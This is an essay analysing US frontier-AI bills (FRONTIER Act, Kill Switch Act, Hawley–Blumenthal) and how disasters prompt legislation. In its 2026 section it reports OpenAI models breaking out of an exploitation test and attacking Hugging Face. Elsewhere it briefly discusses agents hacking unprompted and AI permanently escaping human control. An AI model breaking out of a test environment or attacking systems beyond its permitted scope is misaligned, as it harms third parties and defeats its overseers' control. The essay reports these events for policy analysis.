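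The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require companies to provide their models for testing. A company that refused would lose the right to release its model, which is a harsh penalty, but a company whose model did badly could still release it. The bill also sets no minimum time for testing, so a company could supply its model shortly before launch. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) accepts that the bill gives the Energy Department no power to regulate developers, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would still amount to regulation and would certainly lead to more of it.

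The FRONTIER Act deals better with access that is only nominal, because the verifier must describe any significant limit on what it could see. Its response to a bad result is weaker. When a verifier recommends repairs, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The bill sets a fine for failing to reply, but does not expressly set one for replying and then repairing nothing.

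### Two weeks before launch

Suppose a test shows that a new model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, and the company declines to delay its launch, planned for 14 days later. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government's options depend on whether officials see an imminent catastrophe, which the bill defines as a present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1bn in damage.

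The table assumes that the necessary rules and testers are already in place, and that an earlier report found the company's precautions adequate. In the emergency, the commerce secretary serves an order on day 4 and the company requests a hearing the next day. Everyone else uses all the time the bill allows.

| Day | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act, imminent catastrophe | FRONTIER Act, lesser danger |
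|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The Energy Department can report its finding, recommend precautions and request more material | The verifier alerts the commerce secretary, who can give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem | Commerce can demand an extra assessment |
| 4–6 | As before | The secretary serves a temporary order, which binds the company at once | As before |
| 7–13 | As before | The order stays in force | Commerce receives the verifier's report on day 7 |
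| 14 | The company can launch | Launching would risk fines of up to $10m a day and prison for wilful violators | The company can launch, and its reply to the verifier is due |
| 15–34 | The department can report to Congress | The secretary holds the hearing | The verifier gives its opinion of the reply by day 21, and Commerce receives both by day 28 |
| 35 | As before | The secretary rules on the hearing and can issue a final order restricting the model for another 90 days, which the company can challenge in court immediately | Commerce can demand another assessment |

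The Energy Department would have one awkward way to delay the launch. If it asked on day 12 for training data that would take the company a month to assemble, the company would break the law by launching before it complied. The company could object that the department did not need the data for its tests. Using information requests this way would also confirm the fear that the bill is regulation in disguise.

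For a lesser danger, the FRONTIER Act's timetable is too slow. The company could launch before Commerce had seen its reply or the verifier's opinion of it. The Attorney General might still be able to stop the launch, because large developers would have to follow their own published safety frameworks and a court could order them to do so. If a company had promised in its framework not to release a model with this ability, the government could enforce that promise. Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so the government's power to stop a launch would depend heavily on how specific those requirements were.

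### Is the middle of the pyramid empty?

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, objects that the government would learn about a great deal but could act only on large events. A developer would have to report within 72 hours that it had lost control of a model, even if nobody was hurt, but the commerce secretary could not restrict the model without finding that a catastrophe was imminent. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that this kind of gap lets lesser offences go unpunished.

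The secretary could issue a mild order that bars only certain customers or uses, and would have to describe any repair that would remove the danger. The AI Kill Switch Act allows even narrower orders, under which officials could have individual accounts suspended instead of shutting down a whole system. Both bills offer graduated penalties, but officials could use even the mildest only in an emergency or after an incident.

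The Kill Switch Act's definition of an incident is broader than the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe. It includes ten deaths, $100m in economic damage, or a loss of control that harms nobody. But it excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so Homeland Security could not issue an order in response to the finding in the two-week example.

Anthropic's draft also sets a high threshold for blocking a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Mowshowitz, who thinks this threshold is too high, quotes a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*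 (2026). Cimino said the threshold came from California law and that the power to halt a model needed guarding against abuse, but accepted that it was probably time to revisit the threshold.

ARI fills the gap differently. Each company would have to state in its safety framework which test results would make it stop developing or releasing a model, and the government would set minimum standards for these conditions. If the company and the examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, work on the model would stop until they settled the dispute. In the two-week example, the launch would probably wait without any official having to declare an emergency.

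This depends on tests good enough to justify a halt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a federal framework proposed by OpenAI relies on methods that do not yet exist for its evaluations, its audits and its test-based condition on government purchases. The objection is fair, and it applies to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers too. But it is also a reason to have milder steps, because an uncertain result may justify a two-week delay or a limit on customers even when it could not justify withdrawing the model from everyone.

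### Do daily fines deter companies this large?

OpenAI's 2025 revenue was roughly $13bn, or about $36m a day. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for refusing a verifier, $1m a day, would be less than 3 per cent of that. If a company of that size refused a verifier for two weeks to launch on time, it would be fined up to $14m and take in about $500m in revenue over the same period. If launching on time raised that revenue by 3 per cent, the extra $15m would more than cover the fine, ignoring the cost of serving the new customers.

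The fine would matter more to a smaller developer. A company that just met the bill's revenue threshold would have revenue of about $1.7bn a year, or $4.6m a day, and the same fine would take more than a fifth of it. A fixed fine deters companies less as they grow, a problem the EU's percentage limit avoids.

A company that pays the fine must still give access. If it refuses access for a year, it could owe $365m, and more if a court finds separate violations. A judge could also order it to open its systems and hold its executives in contempt if they refused. State attorneys general could sue for the fines too, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the Justice Department. Daily fines would therefore probably prevent a long refusal, but a company racing to launch might accept them for a few weeks.

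The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's penalty also starts at $1m a day, but that is a minimum, with no maximum. Its ban on releasing untested models would usually cost a company more. If a new model would bring in a fifth of the company's $13bn annual revenue, a two-week delay would cost about $100m in sales.

Penalties for disobeying an emergency order are much higher. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10m a day would equal 28 per cent of that company's daily revenue, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The Kill Switch Act's limit is $20m a day, or 56 per cent. That act also comes closest to tit-for-tat, because officials setting a fine must consider whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily and tried in good faith to comply.

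### Who should be able to stop a model?

The FRONTIER Act would correct several faults in how the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. The secretary would have to state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it, send a copy to Congress within three days, and publish any final order. The bill would also prevent officials, including the president, from using other laws to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

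The bill would still leave a lot of power with one political appointee. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a temporary order until the secretary made it final. A hostile secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Officials could also try to avoid the bill's limits by giving a different reason, as Commerce did in June when it relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence.

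On 10 June, two days before Commerce's letter arrived, Anthropic called on Congress to let the government block or delay models that posed catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). Under the company's October draft bill, Commerce would first have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the judge would decide every question afresh and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that has suffered from a capricious government and now wants to protect itself.

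Cimino replies that Anthropic wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answers that under workplace-safety law a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer receives notice. He takes the risk of political abuse seriously, but argues that some AI accidents would be irreversible, so the government should be able to withdraw a model first and argue afterwards. He adds that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information about what is happening inside the company.

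Anthropic's draft may not protect other companies from the treatment Anthropic received. Cimino said the new court procedure would not replace export controls. Officials could still send another letter like the one in June if they found the court too slow or doubted they would win.

ARI's outline best handles the conflict between acting quickly and preventing abuse. An emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the government would need substantial evidence to win. A vindictive order would therefore lapse or reach a judge within days, while a dangerous model would stay off the market until the judge decided. ARI does not say how long the court would have to decide, which matters to a company that replaces its best model every few months.

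## Laws passed after disasters, and what firms can expect from them

The US Congress has often passed laws to regulate an industry only after people died or lost their savings. If it would do the same after an AI catastrophe, the threat of such a law is already the most severe sanction developers face, even though government testers cannot block a release and federal AI bills have stalled.

The argument rests on two claims, usually made by different people. The first is that governments act late. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how US law could restrict dangerous models, describes action after a catastrophe as the historical pattern. One of its examples is the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The essay *Warning shots* reports, but rejects, a widespread belief that governments will do nothing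 about the largest risks of AI until it causes serious damage. Ed Mills, an analyst at Raymond James, made a milder version of the claim, suggesting that a crisis could overcome President Trump's opposition to an AI law.

The other claim is that companies see such a law coming and take more care to avoid it. Lenox described the chemical industry in similar terms, as one where a single firm's accident could bring stricter rules for all. An AI developer with the same worry might open its models to testers because they could find a flaw before it caused a disaster.

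The threat of new laws after a disaster has one advantage over the other threats, because after many deaths legislators would probably lose more by doing nothing than by acting. A commerce secretary, by contrast, may hesitate to punish a company whose products the government needs.

### Three laws and two failures

| Event | Harm | What existed beforehand | Result in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide, 1937 | About 107 deaths | A drug bill that the Senate had already passed | Law after about 8 months |
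| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | At least 10,000 babies worldwide, 17 of them in the US | A drug bill and more than two years of hearings | Law 11 months after West Germany withdrew the drug |
| Enron, 2001 | More than $60bn in market value | Earlier proposals to restrict auditors | Law after about 8 months |
| Equifax, 2017 | Personal data of about 147 million people | Data-breach bills that had repeatedly failed | Minor measures only |
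| East Palestine, 2023 | No immediate deaths, but a toxic fire and an evacuation | Old disputes over rail safety and no agreed bill | A committee vote after 3 months, then nothing |

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold it without any safety tests, killing people who took it. Selling an untested drug was legal, so federal officials had to seize the medicine on the ground that it was called an "elixir" but lacked the alcohol an elixir should contain. Senator Royal Copeland had been promoting a new drug law since 1933, and the Senate had passed his latest version seven months before the deaths, but the bill had stalled. The disaster led Congress to pass it with a new requirement that companies show a drug to be safe before selling it, which gave the government something close to a veto. President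 Roosevelt signed the bill in June 1938.

The drug law that the United States passed in 1962 is the best historical evidence that a country can legislate after a disaster that mostly happened elsewhere. Thousands of women abroad who took the sedative thalidomide in pregnancy had babies with severe deformities. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, doubted the evidence that the drug was safe and refused to approve it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and opponents had just weakened his bill in committee when the Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962. President Kennedy signed a much stronger version in October.

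The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. By April the House had passed a fairly mild bill on accounting, while Senator Paul Sarbanes was preparing a stricter one. Many expected the two chambers to deadlock, so Enron alone might not have been enough to produce a law. In late June the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to misstating its accounts by $3.8bn, and within five weeks President Bush had signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which set up a regulator for auditors and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts.

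The two failures also produced bills quickly. In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Senators from both parties introduced a rail safety bill within a month. It passed the Senate Commerce Committee in May by 16 votes to 11, but the full Senate never voted on it. Rail companies objected to several provisions, including a requirement for crews of at least two, which the derailed train, with three people aboard, would have met.

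After hackers stole data from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner proposed automatic fines for such breaches. Congress passed only smaller measures, such as free credit freezes. Legislators had argued for years about whether a federal law on data breaches should override state laws, and they still disagreed after the theft.

Five famous cases cannot show how often disasters lead to laws, because people are more likely to remember a disaster if it led to one.

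### Why some disasters lead to laws

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major change becomes possible when three things come together: a problem that people want solved, a proposal that specialists have already worked out, and a favourable political mood. He called such a moment a policy window, and thought it usually closes quickly. Copeland, Kefauver and Sarbanes all had proposals ready or nearly ready when the window opened.

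Thomas Birkland developed the idea of a focusing event in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998). He defined it as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that greater harm could occur later, and comes to the attention of the public and officials at about the same time. A near miss can therefore qualify. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect depends largely on whether organised groups are ready to use it to argue for change. An industry's defenders can also dispute what the event means. After Three Mile Island, opponents of nuclear power said the accident proved reactors were dangerous, while supporters said the safety systems had worked.

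Oil spills show that a disaster can lead to a law even if nobody dies. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been debating liability for spills for more than a decade, partly because it could not agree on whether to override state laws. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later and left the states free to impose stricter liability. A similar dispute over state laws remained unresolved after the Equifax breach. Television pictures of oil-covered birds probably made the spill harder to ignore than a theft of data that most victims never noticed.

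*Policy Shock* (2017), which Edward Balleisen edited with three colleagues, compares governments' responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, and finds no standard reaction. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear plants, while the United States kept its plants running with extra safety measures. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the US government reorganised the agency that oversaw drilling, but Congress did not pass a major drilling safety law. A company therefore has to guess what kind of law, if any, would follow an AI disaster.

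Some AI safety campaigners have reached a similar view. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* argues that people will recognise a disaster as a warning only if they already understand what it means, so the work of building that understanding has to come first. This fits the successful cases, in which reformers had spent months or years preparing.

### What the threat is worth to one company

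An AI company can put a rough value on the threat of a law passed after a disaster. In this illustrative example, extra care lowers the yearly chance that the company's models cause a disaster by one percentage point. A law follows half of such disasters and would cost the company $1bn. The value of the threat is then:

**0.01 × 0.5 × $1bn = $5m a year**

The prospect of the law gives the company a reason to spend up to $5m a year on extra care. If full access for testers costs $20m a year, that prospect justifies it only if access lowers the yearly chance of disaster by at least 4 percentage points. A company that puts its total risk at 2 per cent a year could not achieve that reduction, however good the testers were.

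The same law would also cost four other leading developers $1bn each. The free-riding problem therefore arises again, because the extra care is worth $25m a year to the industry but only $5m to the company that pays for it.

The severity of the law matters too. A law that shut a company out of its main market might cost it $100bn, and if such a law followed half of all disasters, the same extra care would be worth $500m a year. But companies would fight hardest against such a law, and if it had only a 1 per cent chance of passing after a disaster, that care would be worth $10m a year. Much of the disagreement over this apex is about how likely the harshest laws are.

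A company's own losses from a disaster may matter far more than any later law. Norfolk Southern agreed to pay $600m to settle lawsuits over the East Palestine derailment and about $310m more in a settlement with the federal government, although the rail safety bill never passed. If a disaster would cost an AI company $10bn in damages and lost customers, cutting the annual risk by one percentage point would save it an average of $100m a year. The threatened law in the first calculation adds only $5m to that, which is unlikely to persuade a company that ignores the $100m.

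### Who pays for the law, and when

Enron went bankrupt almost eight months before Sarbanes–Oxley became law, so the act could not punish it. Its surviving competitors and thousands of unrelated companies, including those whose accounts had always been honest, had to pay for new audits and controls. A careful AI developer could likewise spend heavily on safety and still face the same law as a rival whose disaster prompted it. The careful developer might spend less on compliance if it already met the new standards, but that is a weaker reward than exemption from the law.

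The cost also comes late, because legislators need months to pass a law and regulators often need longer to write the detailed rules. An impatient developer that gives the delayed cost half the weight of an immediate one would count the $5m as $2.5m.

A law passed in a hurry can also include requirements that don't address the problem that prompted it. The 1962 drug amendments followed the discovery that thalidomide harmed unborn children. They required companies to prove that their drugs worked, but thalidomide did work as a sedative. The requirement was still valuable, and other parts of the act strengthened the government's control over safety. The legal scholar Roberta Romano criticized Sarbanes–Oxley much more harshly in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), arguing that Congress had hurriedly adopted rules on company boards and auditors that existing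 research suggested would do little good.

Companies could also persuade legislators to draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might then say the attack showed the danger of AI in the wrong hands, and ask for freedom to build better defences against pandemics. A law written on that basis might help the most advanced developers move faster.

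Fear of a new law gives companies a reason to hide near misses. If admitting one would raise the chance of the $1bn law by 2 percentage points, the expected cost to the company would be $20m. That is four times the $5m a year that the threat of the same law gives it reason to spend on care. A company may still report a near miss if it expects others to discover it, or if an existing law penalizes companies for not reporting.

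People can easily dismiss near misses, even when everyone knows about them. A reader commenting on the essay about warning shots points out that investigators of industrial explosions usually find a long series of earlier faults. Managers had concluded that the danger was exaggerated because nothing terrible followed at the time. The reader doubts that people will be any better at recognising warning signs from an AI model.

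The threat of a law passed after a disaster doesn't help if the harm is irreversible. Mark and Scher argue that acting only after a catastrophe may be too late with misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If an AI system escaped human control permanently, there might be no legislature left with the power to respond. The threat is also weaker for smaller disasters if a company expects to go bankrupt after causing one, because it would have nothing more to lose from a later law.

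### Could developers restrain one another?

Supporters of the threat can reply that companies facing a shared danger will police one another, as nuclear utilities did after Three Mile Island. Doing so can make financial sense. If one developer could cut a rival's yearly risk of disaster by one percentage point, perhaps by reporting a flaw in the rival's model, the reduced risk of facing the $1bn law would be worth $5m a year to that developer. Finding and reporting the flaw would be worthwhile if it cost $1m, although $5m would not cover the cost of giving outsiders full access to the developer's own models.

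Monitoring by competitors works best for faults that outsiders can see, such as a jailbreak in a public product. Competitors can't see faults in an unreleased model, and a company may be glad to see a rival lose customers after a small accident.

The freight railways' experience suggests caution. A month after the East Palestine derailment, the seven largest companies promised to join a confidential federal system for reporting near misses, which NASA runs much like its system for pilots. By early 2024 only Norfolk Southern had joined, with a trial for about 1,000 workers. Most of the companies delayed even though they had a shared reputation to protect and a bill was pending in the Senate.

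### After the spring models and the summer breaches

The events of 2026 tested whether AI near misses with no mass casualties could prompt legislators to act. The US government responded to Anthropic's Mythos models in the spring and early summer with measures ranging from testing agreements to export controls, none of which needed a vote in Congress.

A more serious warning came in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their ability to exploit vulnerable software and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). It announced the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. The immediate consequences were limited, but many observers called the attack a "warning shot", and Booth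 noted that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have had much worse consequences.

The AI Kill Switch Act was public by 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In early September, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, described on 1 October, would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack someone (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

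The Hawley–Murphy bill would avoid one of the main weaknesses of a post-disaster law, because the company responsible would bear the penalty. It also addresses a gap in existing law. The main US hacking statute generally requires intent to break into a computer without permission, but in many of the summer's incidents no person had told the agent to break in, according to Johnson (2026), *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

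A researcher's resignation seems to have done more than the breaches to prompt the bill with the best chance of passing. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people close to the talks said this was the main motive for the bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were writing. Senate negotiators considered a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, combined with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

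However, the political mood was not favourable enough to pass a law. In mid-September Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said they could regulate themselves, and no bill had enough support to pass (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed a kill switch that companies would control, because he thought a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). By 29 September the Klobuchar talks had also stalled, and Cruz said a committee could not take up the bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

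On the same day, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. They promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text said that turning the steps into law might later make sense (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The White House later gave developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

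The accord offers some support for the idea that companies restrain themselves when a harsher law seems possible. Even Meta, which had stayed out of the known testing agreements, signed it. But the accord relies on auditors hired by the companies rather than government testers, and it gave opponents of regulation evidence that self-policing was working. Two weeks earlier, a coalition of campaign groups had told senators in a letter published by ARI (2026) that voluntary transparency would remain inadequate without binding federal standards.

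OpenAI's behaviour fits the theory better. On 9 September it urged congressional offices to "act now" on AI safety legislation. A company that expects a disaster to bring a harsh law has good reason to seek a milder one first, although OpenAI already wanted a single federal standard to replace state laws.

### Did the near misses move any bill?

In September Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills, one to create independent organisations that assess frontier models and another to register AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both in early 2025, so the incidents may have helped them pass but did not prompt them. The laws set deadlines as late as January 2028 and January 2029, and neither law includes a kill switch.

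Officials who already had legal powers could act fastest. The European Commission sent its first formal requests to AI developers five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, using powers that legislators had granted in 2024. In the US, members of Congress quickly introduced several bills in response to the incidents, as they had after the East Palestine train derailment, but no federal bill on frontier models had become law by early December.

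People also disagreed about what the incidents meant. At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations and new rules. Johnson reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, answered that people had designed the test environments, issued the passwords and supervised the agents, so the government should use existing laws against careless operators. The two sides could agree on every fact and still draw opposite conclusions, as people did after Three Mile Island. Chilson was right that human decisions contributed, but that does not settle whether existing law gives companies enough reason to decide differently next time.

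By then the November election had changed the political mood more than the incidents had. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals before Congress: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

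It is too early to say that the events of summer 2026 failed to produce a law. Congress took about eight months to legislate after both the sulfanilamide deaths and Enron's collapse, and eight months from OpenAI's disclosure would be late March 2027. If a worse incident happens first, legislators will probably use an existing bill, as they did in 1938 and 1962. Developers can therefore learn more about the law they would face from these three drafts than from the milder bills of 2025. Any company that still puts the cost at $1bn should check whether that figure allows for a veto.
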